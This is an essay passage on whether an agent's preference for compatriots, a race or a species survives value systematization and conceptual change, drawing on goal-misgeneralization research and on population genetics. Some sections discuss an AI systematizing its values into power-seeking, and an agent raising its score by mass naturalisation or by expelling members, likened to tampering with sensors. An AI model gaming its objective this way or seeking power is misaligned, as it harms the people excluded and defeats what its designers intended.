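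One commenter on Ngo's essay doubts that an agent would have any reason to replace its values with a simpler one. If it values X, Y and Z and finds that a simpler value W would generate all three, it can use W as a shortcut and still care only about X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy because this helps them both, but still value everyone else's welfare only as a means to theirs. Ngo replies that old values are often too poorly defined to keep as they are. A person with two conflicting rules may have no way to choose between them, and a systematic value provides one.

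This reply gives the agent a reason to make its values clearer, but the agent can do that without becoming impartial. If the 5-to-1 agent can't decide between citizenship and ancestry, it can adopt a precise nationality law and keep valuing foreigners at 1. It can also add exceptions to its rules one at a time. Another commenter compares this with skill at chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve.

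### Value concretization

Ngo describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a value becomes narrower and more specific. In his example, an AI system learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn as much reward as valuing resources. If valuing money is also simpler, the broader value may disappear during training.

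Concretization can also remove a value. Suppose an agent has N values and brings N − 1 of them under a single principle. The leftover value then accounts for a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity, so the agent can simplify its values considerably by discarding it.

An agent might bring its concerns for friends, strangers and animals under a principle of reducing suffering and find that its patriotism doesn't fit. If it discarded its patriotism, the weight it gives a compatriot would fall from 5 to 1.

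But an agent could instead discard its concern for foreigners. Suppose it values its nation's language, landscape, football team and people, and unifies these under the principle that its nation should flourish. The weight of 1 for foreigners now looks like an unnecessary complication. If the agent discards it, the weights become 5 and 0, and the northern clinic wins by 15 to 0. The agent might also stop caring about some of its compatriots. If it only dealt with residents of the capital, its concern could narrow to them, as the concern for resources narrowed to money.

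### Simple values that favour a group

The main difficulty with this route to impartiality is that many partial values are also simple and general. "Everyone should favour their own group" covers loyalty to family, town and nation, and "Maximise my group's power" is just as short. Ngo suggests that maximising power would plausibly remain a fairly simple value even for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He adds that maximising human flourishing might not be much more complicated. He thinks an AI system that valued curiosity, tools and resources might systematise them into gaining power over the world, while one that valued human morality and coordination with other AI systems might come to value benevolence towards other agents.

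An invented calculation shows how much depends on the balance between simplicity and conservatism. Suppose the 5-to-1 agent has accumulated nine rules about whom to favour and has used them to reach 12 verdicts that it still endorses. It gives each possible replacement a cost:

cost = number of rules + λ × (number of old verdicts reversed)

A higher λ makes the agent more conservative.

| Value | Rules | Verdicts reversed | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 0.1 |
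|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original nine rules | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone should favour their own group | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Equal weight for everyone | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Maximise my nation's power | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The more conservative agent adopts general group loyalty and can keep funding the northern clinic. The less conservative one gives up group loyalty but narrowly prefers national power to equal weights. If national power reversed seven verdicts instead of five, its penalty would be 1.7 and the agent would become impartial. Whether an agent becomes impartial therefore depends on the values it started with as well as on how strongly it prefers simplicity.

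An agent that maximised its nation's power might not help its compatriots. If the three northern patients were retired, curing them might add nothing to national power, and the agent might fund the southern clinic to please an ally. It would then make the same choice as the impartial agent, but for a different reason.

The number of rules also depends on the rest of the agent's world model. Ngo points out that a value is simpler to represent if it uses concepts the agent already needs for prediction. An agent that still uses "nation" to predict people's behaviour can keep a national preference with little added complexity. If an ontological shift replaces that concept with separate entries for citizenship, ancestry and upbringing, the preference becomes more complicated, and giving everyone equal weight becomes simpler by comparison. This is the best reason to think that a better world model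 would itself favour impartiality. However, that advantage could disappear if the shift also split the concept of a person, as in Dai's future of copied and merged minds, because "equal weight for everyone" would then need extra rules for counting people.

Some researchers are more optimistic about where AI systems' values are heading. In *Dialogue*, a recent online exchange on whether good is a natural category, one participant proposes that leading language models "grokked" goodness at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, coming to understand what it means to be good rather than merely mirroring human values. Grokking is a dramatic improvement in how well a neural network generalises after its progress in training seemed to have stopped. Ngo had used the phrase "grokking values" to sum up systematization. If this is right, such models are less likely to maximise one group's power.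 But they might still not be impartial, since a model that understands goodness very well could agree with Scheffler that people owe more to those close to them.

### What would lead the 5-to-1 agent to equal weights

Four premises would together take the agent from weights of 5 and 1 to equal weights:

1. Its rule must not name any particular group. This excludes "everyone should give Norwegians a weight of 5".
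2. Its rule must give each patient the same weight whoever applies it. This excludes "everyone should favour their own group".
3. Among a patient's general features, only the capacity to benefit affects the weight. This excludes "give a weight of 5 to highly intelligent people", which names no group and gives the same answer whoever applies it.
4. The northern and southern patients have this capacity equally.

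All 13 patients then get the same positive weight, so the southern clinic wins.

Better knowledge of the world can establish the fourth premise, for example by showing that the foreigners suffer from the disease as much as the compatriots do. It can also support the third indirectly, if the features an agent admired in its compatriots turn out to be equally common abroad. The first premise is a demand for generality, which many patriots would accept. Singer once held a theory of this kind, developed by the philosopher R. M. Hare. Under that theory, anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to apply it to all similar cases, whatever their own position in them. Singer derived a form of utilitarianism from it before he came to regard ethics as objective.

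Patriots and impartialists disagree most sharply about the second premise. Suppose another agent, from the southern patients' country, also follows the rule that everyone should favour their own group. It scores the northern clinic at 3 and the southern clinic at 50, while the 5-to-1 agent scores them at 15 and 10. The two agents can agree on every fact about the patients, and each can accept that the other is right to follow the rule. An impartialist would object that ten cures can't be both better and worse than three. The agents could reply that each was deciding what it had most reason to do, as two parents might when each saves their own child.

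## The view that the preference attaches to a substitute

On this view, an agent may keep a group preference through an ontological shift but end up favouring different people, because the preference moves to something that used to accompany membership, such as a passport, an accent or a line of descent. Proxy rebinding is this shift of a value from its original object to a feature that used to accompany it but no longer does.

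The view is a prediction about what agents will do, so it is compatible with the claim that no translation is privileged. Even if neither citizenship nor ancestry is the correct replacement for "compatriot", the 5-to-1 agent still has to fund one clinic or the other. Something in its training or reasoning will determine which, possibly without the agent ever noticing that it had a choice.

### How a concept comes apart

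In 2020 the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for the problems that arise when an agent moves from one imperfect model to another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. A concept splinters when those features separate and the label no longer fits well. In the primer's example, people once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain accompanied it. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking about the next day, so a police robot with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

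The concept "compatriot" can split in the same way. Once the agent's model represents passport, ancestry, language and residence separately, the extra weight it gave to compatriots attaches to one of these features or a mixture of several. The agent's past choices may not indicate which feature the weight was for. The outcome may depend on how easily the agent detects each feature or which it learned first, and neither has much to do with why anyone would favour compatriots.

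John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* gives another reason to expect substitutes. People mostly value things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than the sights and sounds they infer them from. Wentworth calls these inferred things latent variables. They belong to a person's model of the world, and some may match nothing outside it, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to these variables, and what it means for them to correspond. The problem should have a good answer for "tree", since any observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, but it probably has none for "ghost".

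If an AI system gets the correspondence wrong, it may pursue evidence of a thing instead of the thing itself. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. People rank a world low if its news photographs show mass graves, but they overlook killings that no one photographed. The system concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. People also infer nationality, often from papers or an accent. An agent that learned whom to favour by watching border guards might come to value passports, including convincing forgeries.

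### A thousand people

An invented example shows how many people a substitution can affect. Among 1,000 people, 200 hold the national passport, 300 have the national ancestry and 120 have both. That leaves 80 with only the passport, 180 with only the ancestry and 620 with neither.

| What carries the extra weight | Both (120) | Passport only (80) | Ancestry only (180) | Neither (620) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
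| Passport | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ancestry | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Half each | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the value moves from passport to ancestry, the weight given to 80 people falls from 5 to 1 and the weight given to 180 others rises from 1 to 5. The switch therefore affects 260 people, more than the agent originally favoured. Three in five of the people it now favours were previously outsiders. An even mixture of the two criteria would change the weights less, but for the same 260 people. Under any of these weightings, the agent could describe its policy as "favour compatriots".

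The other 740 people keep their old weights, so designers could watch the agent deal only with them for years without learning which feature it had come to value.

### What trained agents do

Researchers have produced similar substitutions in much simpler agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one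 its training rewarded.

Agents did much better when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is a closer match to a group preference because the goal had two visible features. An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it was usually following colour rather than shape.

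In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of choice much more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one goal and most with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of which combined features in ways the agent had never seen.

The agents' choices were fairly coherent, even though their training had never ranked these objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on three-quarters of the pairs. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This is evidence that a value can attach to new inputs without anyone having chosen those inputs.

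Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the goal object is worth pursuing. The values of more noticeable features rise faster. If an agent starts with no values and trains fully on a red cross, their fitted numbers imply that about two-thirds of the value goes to the shape and one-third to the colour. If ancestry and passport divided the 5-to-1 agent's extra weight of 4 in those proportions, someone with only the ancestry would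 get a weight of about 3.7, and someone with only the passport about 2.3.

Features that an agent learned to value in its first stage of training also kept some value after the second, even when the second goal lacked them. When both goals shared a feature, its value grew and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent that first learned to favour people by ancestry might keep some of that preference after being trained to favour them by passport. However, the order of training explained only a little of the variation, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted almost as well.

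These results don't indicate whether ancestry would matter more than passports. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and they attribute the importance of shape to a known bias of that type of network. In the earlier maze experiment, colour mattered more than shape.

The experiments also differ from an ontological shift in that the agents kept the same networks during the tests and only their surroundings changed. The experiments show that training can leave a goal ambiguous and that an agent may resolve the ambiguity without deliberating. An agent that adopted a new world model could consider what it had cared about, which the CoinRun agent had no means of doing.

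Theoretical work shows that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training that accepts any agent whose average performance is within a small margin of the best. They prove that such an agent may pursue a proxy if situations where the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour make up a share of training no larger than that margin. With a margin of 1 per cent, for example, an agent could treat every naturalised citizen wrongly and still pass, provided that such people appeared in at most 1 per cent of its training cases. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if the intended goal and an unintended one recommend the same best behaviour throughout training, the result may be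 a very capable agent that pursues the unintended goal. Neither paper's result gives the probability of this happening.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different method avoids the problem. It trains the agent on whichever situations make it fall furthest short of the best possible score. If a simulated mouse heads for the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is, the method moves the cheese until the mouse learns to follow it. In experiments, current versions were better than ordinary training at preventing agents from learning proxies, though they didn't succeed every time. The method also needs a reliable reward in the situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal. For a group preference, someone would have to specify how much weight to give a naturalised citizen with no national grandparents, which is the question in dispute.

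### Changing who counts

Citizenship is a risky substitute because, as Searle's account implies, institutions confer it. An agent with influence over those institutions can raise its score by changing who is a citizen.

Suppose the agent adds up the welfare of the 1,000 people, counting passport holders five times, and everyone has a welfare of 1. The total is 200 × 5 + 800 × 1 = 1,800. If the agent gets everyone naturalised, the total rises to 5,000, though nobody is better off. Each new passport adds 4 points, which is as much as raising the welfare of four foreigners from 1 to 2 would add.

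The same manoeuvre is possible with the clinics. If the agent could naturalise the ten southern patients before treating them, the southern clinic would score 50 instead of 10. The agent would then cure ten people instead of three. An impartial observer would welcome this, but a patriot would be unlikely to consider it loyalty.

Other goals give the agent a reason to expel members. Suppose it wants the highest possible average welfare among members, and 150 members have a welfare of 1 while 50 have 0. Expelling the 50 raises the average from 0.75 to 1. An agent that adds up welfare gains nothing by expelling people at 0, but it would gain by expelling anyone with negative welfare, because their suffering would then count once instead of five times.

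These manoeuvres resemble a kind of cheating that Franklin and colleagues describe, in which an AI system meant to reduce carbon emissions tampers with the sensors instead. The system's designers can object that the readings are false, but people who become citizens in a mass naturalisation really are citizens, so the agent has achieved its goal exactly as stated.

States sometimes change who counts as a citizen on a very large scale. On 23 September 2013 the Constitutional Court of the Dominican Republic ruled that Juliana Deguis Pierre did not qualify for citizenship, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR 2013). She was born in the country to Haitian parents, and officials had registered her as Dominican at birth. The court applied its interpretation retroactively and ordered officials to search birth records back to 1929 for similar cases. A 2012 survey had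 found 209,912 people born in the country to parents of Haitian origin.

The court did this by reinterpreting earlier constitutions. According to the timeline in the IACHR's *Dominican Republic*, constitutions from 1929 onwards had granted citizenship to people born in the country, except for the children of diplomats and of foreigners "in transit". The court held that the children of migrants without legal status had never been entitled to it.

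A ruling in the Dominican Republic stripped more than 200,000 people of their nationality, according to El País' *Doce años sin patria en República Dominicana* (2026). They had grown up in the country, spoke Spanish, and had their families and jobs there. An agent that had attached its value to citizenship would have cut their weight from 5 to 1 on the day of the ruling, while one that had attached it to language or upbringing would have kept their weight at 5.

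The ruling harmed the people it excluded. The IACHR reports that, among other things, they could not marry, register a child's birth, open a bank account or vote. An agent that maximised the average welfare of members would ignore this harm, because it fell on people who were no longer members. The Commission attributes the policy to racial discrimination, and it could have happened without anyone maximising a score.

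Restoring the status has been slow. A 2014 law helped some of those affected, but El País reports an estimate by the campaign group Reconoci.do that about 150,000 people still had unresolved status in 2025. Diario Libre's *El TC ordena concluir en 10 días la naturalización de haitianos* (2026) describes 16 people of Haitian origin whom presidents had naturalised by decree in 2020 and 2021. The interior ministry had never sworn them in, so they could not get identity cards. In June 2026 the Constitutional Court ordered the ministry to finish the process within ten days.

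### Fixing the membership

One way to remove the incentive is to attach the value to the particular people who were members on a certain date, even if their status later changes. Philosophers use "extension" to mean the set of things a concept applies to, so this agent values the old extension of "compatriot". Naturalising everyone would leave the total at 1,800, and expelling the 50 unhappiest members would leave the average at 0.75, because the agent would still count them.

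The choice of date matters, however. A list of Dominican citizens from the day before the ruling would include Deguis Pierre, and a list that followed the ruling would leave her out. Also, unless the agent had a rule for adding people, almost nobody on the list would be alive after a century or so, and the agent would give nearly everyone a weight of 1. If the rule added the children of people already on the list, the substitute would be ancestry.

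The agent could instead fix the rule and let the membership vary, for example by using the nationality law of a given year. This would protect it against later legislation. But the Dominican court reached its result by reinterpreting old constitutions, so the agent would have to fix an interpretation of the law as well as its text. It would also have to ignore naturalisations it arranged itself, because otherwise it could still create new members under the old law.

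### Asking and extrapolating

A more flexible agent would follow Arbital's advice and ask someone when the features diverged. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent could hand control to an expert whenever it seemed uncertain, which improved its results. But it mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Having the agent ask when it saw unusual images worked better, but no method clearly beat asking at random moments.

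The agent's internal state apparently didn't represent the coin at all. Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one given the raw image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal state asked more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to be responding to ledges. An agent can't ask about a difference it doesn't represent. The 5-to-1 agent would be better placed after the kind of shift that splits "compatriot", because its new model has separate entries for passport and ancestry.

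Language-model agents can also learn when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 120 tasks made their requests more accurate, and that training on database queries also improved their requests in software engineering. An agent with this skill might recognise that it should ask about a naturalised citizen, but its adviser may have no settled view.

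Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm for this, called ACE, in the game *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards, and produced two hypotheses about its goal, which were reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person picked the correct hypothesis from images illustrating each, and the agent trained further on that goal.

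| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent hardly did better than one that kept moving right and got the coin by accident. The agent trained with ACE did clearly better after a single human choice, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It had also practised in the new levels, which the standard agent had not. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it in only one game.

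The 5-to-1 agent could form the hypotheses "passport" and "ancestry" in the same way. Averaging them would give a weight of 3 to each of the 260 people who have just one of the two. In CoinRun, averaging works fairly well because an agent can often collect the coin and then reach the end of the level. With money for only one clinic, the agent can't satisfy both hypotheses when they conflict. It could ask a person to choose, but one answer would be enough only if there were two candidates and one of them was right. If the value might attach to passport, ancestry, language or residence, or to some mixture of them, the agent would need many more answers.

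## Do race and species survive as categories?

Citizenship depends on rules that people accept, so biologists can't determine it by examining bodies. But people who divided humanity into races, or who set humans apart from other animals, usually claimed to be describing divisions in nature. Biologists have spent decades checking both claims, so race and species show what can happen to a group preference when scientists revise the group it refers to.

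### The genetics of race

The traditional concept of race was specific enough to test. According to James and Burgos (2025), it divided humanity into a few groups, each with an inherited biological foundation. All the members of a race, and nobody else, were supposed to share some set of biological characteristics. If geneticists had found such characteristics, an agent with a racial preference could have kept that preference and defined its favoured group more precisely, as chemists did when they defined gold by its 79 protons.

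In 1972 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin measured how much of human genetic variation the usual races account for. He had data on 17 blood groups and enzymes, as *Diversity and its causes* recounts, and he sorted the populations into seven races. Novembre (2022), in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*, explains the method. For each gene, Lewontin calculated

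H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the frequency of variant i. H is 0 if everybody has the same variant and 1 if two variants are equally common. The average diversity within a single population came to 85.4 per cent of the diversity of the whole species. Differences between populations of the same race accounted for another 8.3 per cent, and differences between races for only 6.3 per cent.

Novembre also expresses this in terms of message length. If the receiver already knows a person's race, a message giving that person's variants one gene at a time, in as few digits as possible, can be 6.3 per cent shorter on average. An agent that keeps categories to make predictions would therefore gain little from race, at least for a typical gene.

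Lewontin concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance. Later studies, using different populations and kinds of genetic data, have mostly found that 80 to 95 per cent of genetic variation lies within populations. Estimates of how the rest divides between races and the populations within them are less stable, because they depend on which populations are assigned to each race. Skin colour is an exception to the general pattern, with about 91 per cent of its variation lying between populations, so people who judge by appearance will overestimate how much races differ in other ways.

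Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted Lewontin's figures but called his conclusion a fallacy. Edwards imagined two populations in which a certain gene variant has frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7. The share of variation within populations is then 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, close to Lewontin's figure, and guesses about a person's population based on this gene will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. With 100 such genes, members of one population will carry about 30 of the variants and members of the other about 70, with a standard deviation of less than 5, so almost nobody will be misplaced. Even 21 genes would bring the error below 3 per cent. For each gene taken separately, 84 per cent of the variation is still within populations, and the extra information comes from the correlations between genes.

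Novembre argues that Lewontin and Edwards were answering different questions. Lewontin asked how much a person's race reveals about a typical gene, while Edwards asked whether many genes together reveal a person's population. Their answers, "not much" and "yes", are compatible. Novembre cites a study that compared people at 100 places in the genome and found that two people from different populations were more alike than two from the same population about 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared many thousands of places, this never happened.

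Edwards's argument doesn't show that races are an especially natural way to divide people. In 1976 two other critics of Lewontin, Richard Spielman and Peter Smouse, used several genes at once to assign Amazonian people to their villages, or clusters of villages, better than chance. With enough data, geneticists can distinguish even populations that differ very slightly. An agent that favoured a race because its members are genetically recognisable would have the same reason to favour a village.

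### Clusters and clines

In *Genetic structure of human populations* (2002), the geneticist Noah Rosenberg and his colleagues analysed 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations, without giving their computer program any information about where people came from. The program sorts people into a number of clusters chosen by the user and estimates what fraction of each person's ancestry belongs to each cluster. With five clusters, the groups roughly matched Africa, East Asia, Oceania, the Americas, and a region made up of Europe and the part of Asia south and west of the Himalayas. With six, the additional cluster consisted largely of the Kalash, a small, isolated people in north-west Pakistan. Differences among the major groups accounted for only 3 to 5 per cent of all the genetic variation.

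Two other geneticists, David Serre and Svante Pääbo, objected that the clusters came from uneven sampling. Human gene frequencies mostly change gradually with distance, in gradients that biologists call clines, and a researcher who samples a few distant places along a gradient will find what look like separate groups. Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005) replied in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, using 993 markers and 367,220 runs of the program. They found that how evenly the sample covered the globe made little difference to the clusters. Populations on opposite sides of a geographic barrier tended to differ slightly more than populations the same distance apart on one side of it, and the program was apparently detecting these small jumps. Many people from places between the main regions belonged partly to more than one cluster.

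The clusters are not simply an artefact, but they don't give an agent enough to define a racial preference. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 5 to people in the cluster that includes Europe and western and southern Asia, and a weight of 1 to everyone else. In the 2002 analysis, a Kalash patient would get a weight of about 5 if the user chose five clusters and about 1 if the user chose six. Someone with 60 per cent membership in the favoured cluster would get 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 if the agent counted partial membership, and 5 or 1 if it treated membership as all or nothing. With 993 markers, the best-fitting run for six clusters split Native Americans in two and kept the Kalash in the favoured cluster, but the other nine runs separated a cluster resembling the Kalash one.

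The clusters also do not reliably follow relatedness. *Population Genomics and the Statistical Values of Race* describes an analysis in which one set of African populations split first from the common ancestral population, and the other Africans and the ancestors of non-Africans separated later. If that is right, an agent that favoured Africans for their common descent would favour the first set over non-Africans, even though non-Africans are more closely related to the other Africans.

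### Three answers to what race is

Philosophers have drawn three main conclusions from evidence of this kind, and each has different implications for an agent that favours a race.

Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack hold that there are no races. Appiah argued in 1985 that race has no biological basis. Zack, in *Philosophy of Science and Race* (2002), argues that people who talk about races wrongly assume that scientists could back them up. On this view, race is eliminated as a category, as demons were, so an agent with a racial preference would be in the same position as one that had stopped believing in national essences. Appiah doesn't deny that people call one another Black or white, or that these labels shape their lives. The agent could go on favouring everyone who bears a certain label, but it would then be favouring them for what other people call them.

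Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, thinks it would be odd to settle what something is by asking when people would use the word for it. Learning what silverfish are, for example, took research. She argues that races are social positions. Roughly, a group is a race when others treat its members as subordinate or privileged and single them out by real or imagined bodily features that supposedly show which part of the world their ancestors came from. Races in this sense are real and have large effects, and advances in genetics wouldn't eliminate them.

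A preference for one race could survive on Haslanger's account, but the people it favoured could vary by country. A woman might belong to one race in Brazil and another in the United States, so the agent might have to give her interests different weight in each country. If racial hierarchy ended, the race would have no members left to favour. An agent that valued having a privileged race to favour would therefore have a motive to preserve the hierarchy. Someone who supports a subordinated group because others mistreat its members would want the hierarchy to end, and would count the end of the category as a success.

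The third answer is that races are biological groups in a modest sense. Michael Hardimon and Quayshawn Spencer defend different versions of this view, which *The risk of biological race* (Neto, 2025) sets out and criticises. Hardimon and Spencer both reject racial essences and racial hierarchy, and hold that races differ mainly in superficial features such as skin colour and hair texture. Spencer's version covers only the United States, where he argues that the racial terms in the census refer to the five continental clusters. He considers these clusters a real biological kind because population geneticists use them to make well-supported generalisations within a productive research programme.

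Critics reply that nothing in the data favours five clusters over six or seven, and that more thorough sampling within Africa, where most human genetic diversity is, would produce different clusters. They also object that the clusters don't match what Americans mean by racial terms. For example, the census counts a woman with Indian parents as Asian, but the five-cluster analysis groups her with Europeans. An agent that had learned to favour Asians from census forms would give her 5, while one that had updated its concept from Rosenberg's clusters would give her 1. Neto also objects on moral grounds that calling race biologically real risks harm, so defenders of the claim need an especially convincing case that the category is useful. He thinks they haven't made one.

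This answer is the most favourable of the three to a racial preference, since the agent would still have a biological group to favour. But it removes the usual justification for the preference, since the group's members would share little except ancestry from one part of the world and some visible features.

Edwards, who did more than most to defend genetic classification, warned against drawing moral conclusions from it in either direction. He thought basing people's moral equality on their biological similarity was a dangerous mistake, because any difference scientists later found would become an argument for inequality. An impartial agent doesn't need Lewontin's 85 per cent figure to justify its impartiality, so Edwards's defence of classification gives it no reason to become partial.

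### Current scientific advice on race

*Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research*, a 2023 report from the US National Academies, recommends that researchers not use race as a proxy for human genetic variation or assign people to genetic ancestry groups because of their race. It also warns against assuming that any grouping is uniform, sharply bounded or stable over time. It advises researchers to choose a description that suits their question, and doesn't offer a better list of groups. The question may be about ancestry, geography, ethnicity or something in the environment that they could measure directly.

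This resembles the shift described earlier, in which an agent replaces one entry for nationality with several narrower ones. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) gives the example of sickle cell disease, which doctors in the United States have stereotyped as a Black disease. The sickle cell trait protects against malaria, and its distribution follows the history of malaria, so that history is a better predictor than race of who carries it. The report also says that race shapes how people see themselves and how others treat them, so medical researchers still need it to track inequalities in health.

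The advice hasn't ended the public argument. The White House's 2025 executive order *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History* criticised a Smithsonian exhibition for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality. Live Science's *Scientific consensus shows race is a human invention, not biological reality* defended that view. Goodman and Sear's *‘Race realism’* (November 2026) argued against people who present racial differences as established biology.

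Part of the confusion may come from DNA ancestry tests, which millions of people have taken. The tests look for markers that are more common in some populations than in others. Kampourakis and Fux (2025), in *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, point out that such a marker indicates that someone belongs to a group but is not a criterion for belonging to it. They argue that people tend to confuse the two because they already believe groups have an inner essence, and they easily take DNA to be that essence. An agent that made this mistake might favour whoever had the markers, which would be a case of proxy rebinding.

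### Why biologists have several species concepts

Species has fared much better than race as a category. Biologists use it constantly, and no scientific body advises against using it, but biologists have no single definition of a species.

The best-known definition of a species comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who described it in 1942 as a group of natural populations that can interbreed with one another but not with other such groups. This explains why species stay distinct, since genes don't flow between them. But it doesn't apply to bacteria and other organisms that reproduce without sex, and nobody can check whether two fossils could have mated. Many botanists also find it awkward, because recognisably different species of oak often produce hybrids. Other biologists therefore define a species as the smallest group with a shared ancestry that some trait distinguishes from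 other groups, or as a lineage with its own ecological niche. In 1997 the zoologist Richard Mayden listed more than 20 definitions.

The choice of definition affects how many species are counted. A group isolated on an island for a few thousand years may have a distinctive trait but still be able to interbreed with its mainland relatives, so it will be a species by one definition and not by the other. Kevin de Queiroz, another zoologist, suggests that most definitions share the idea that a species is a separately evolving lineage, but differ over which sign of separation to require. Because these signs appear at different times, on this view the definitions should conflict for lineages that are partway through splitting, but rarely for those that split long ago.

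The species category is easy to apply to living humans. Biologists count them all as one species, and their nearest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, split from the human lineage at least five million years ago. An agent that gives humans a weight of 5 and other animals a weight of 1 can learn everything biologists know about species without having to change the weight of any living animal, human or not.

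### Species as individuals

An agent that favours humans might still have to change its mind about what it has been favouring. People have often assumed that humans share an essence, such as reason, that makes them human. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, in the sense that a particular family or river is one, rather than a kind of thing with an essence. It begins at a certain time and place, changes, and eventually ends. An organism belongs to the species by being part of that history, much as a branch belongs to a tree by having grown from it.

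Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it formed. Hull argued that membership in a species depends instead on descent. On his view, if animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved again, they would be a new species, because the pterodactyl lineage has ended. By the same reasoning, beings on a distant planet who happened to match humans gene for gene wouldn't be human, and a baby born without the capacity for reason is fully human because its parents are human.

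Hull was also suspicious of attempts to base human rights on a shared human nature. Natural selection works on variation, so he thought a trait that all humans and no other animals have would be a temporary accident, if there is one at all. Some philosophers disagree with Hull and think species are kinds. Richard Boyd, for instance, proposed that they are kinds held together by clusters of traits that usually occur together because of interbreeding and common descent. But Boyd doesn't require every member to have any one trait, so his account doesn't support the idea that species have essences either.

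If Ghiselin and Hull are right, "human" names a particular group, as "Norwegian" does, rather than a general kind, as "gold" does. One premise of the argument for equal weights was that an agent's rule must not name any particular group. A rule that gives weight 5 to rational beings meets that condition, but one that gives weight 5 to *Homo sapiens* would not, because the Latin name would work like a family's surname. Someone who rejects patriotism because it favours a particular group would then need to explain why favouring humans is any different.

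### Ring species and Neanderthals

The edges of a species can be unclear even among living animals. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring of mountains around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but the populations at its two ends seldom interbreed where they meet in the south. Biologists call this a ring species. Clear examples are rare, and closer study has found that some famous ones don't fit, but one is enough to show that "can interbreed with" doesn't always divide animals into separate groups.

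Suppose the salamanders form five populations, A to E, and an agent favours A and whatever can interbreed with it. The agent might give B a weight of 5 and E a weight of 1, although no point along the ring divides one species from another. If it instead favours everything connected to A by a chain of interbreeding populations, E also gets 5.

The second rule has surprising results for humans. In his 1993 essay *Gaps in the Mind*, Richard Dawkins pointed out that a similar chain connects people to chimpanzees. It runs back through human ancestors to the last common ancestor and forward again to living chimpanzees, and every mother in it belonged to the same species as her child. People can draw a sharp line around humanity only because the intermediates are dead, and Dawkins thought this was a weak foundation for a moral system. A defender could answer that many useful distinctions depend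 on what happens to exist, and that nobody has to decide how to treat intermediates they will never meet.

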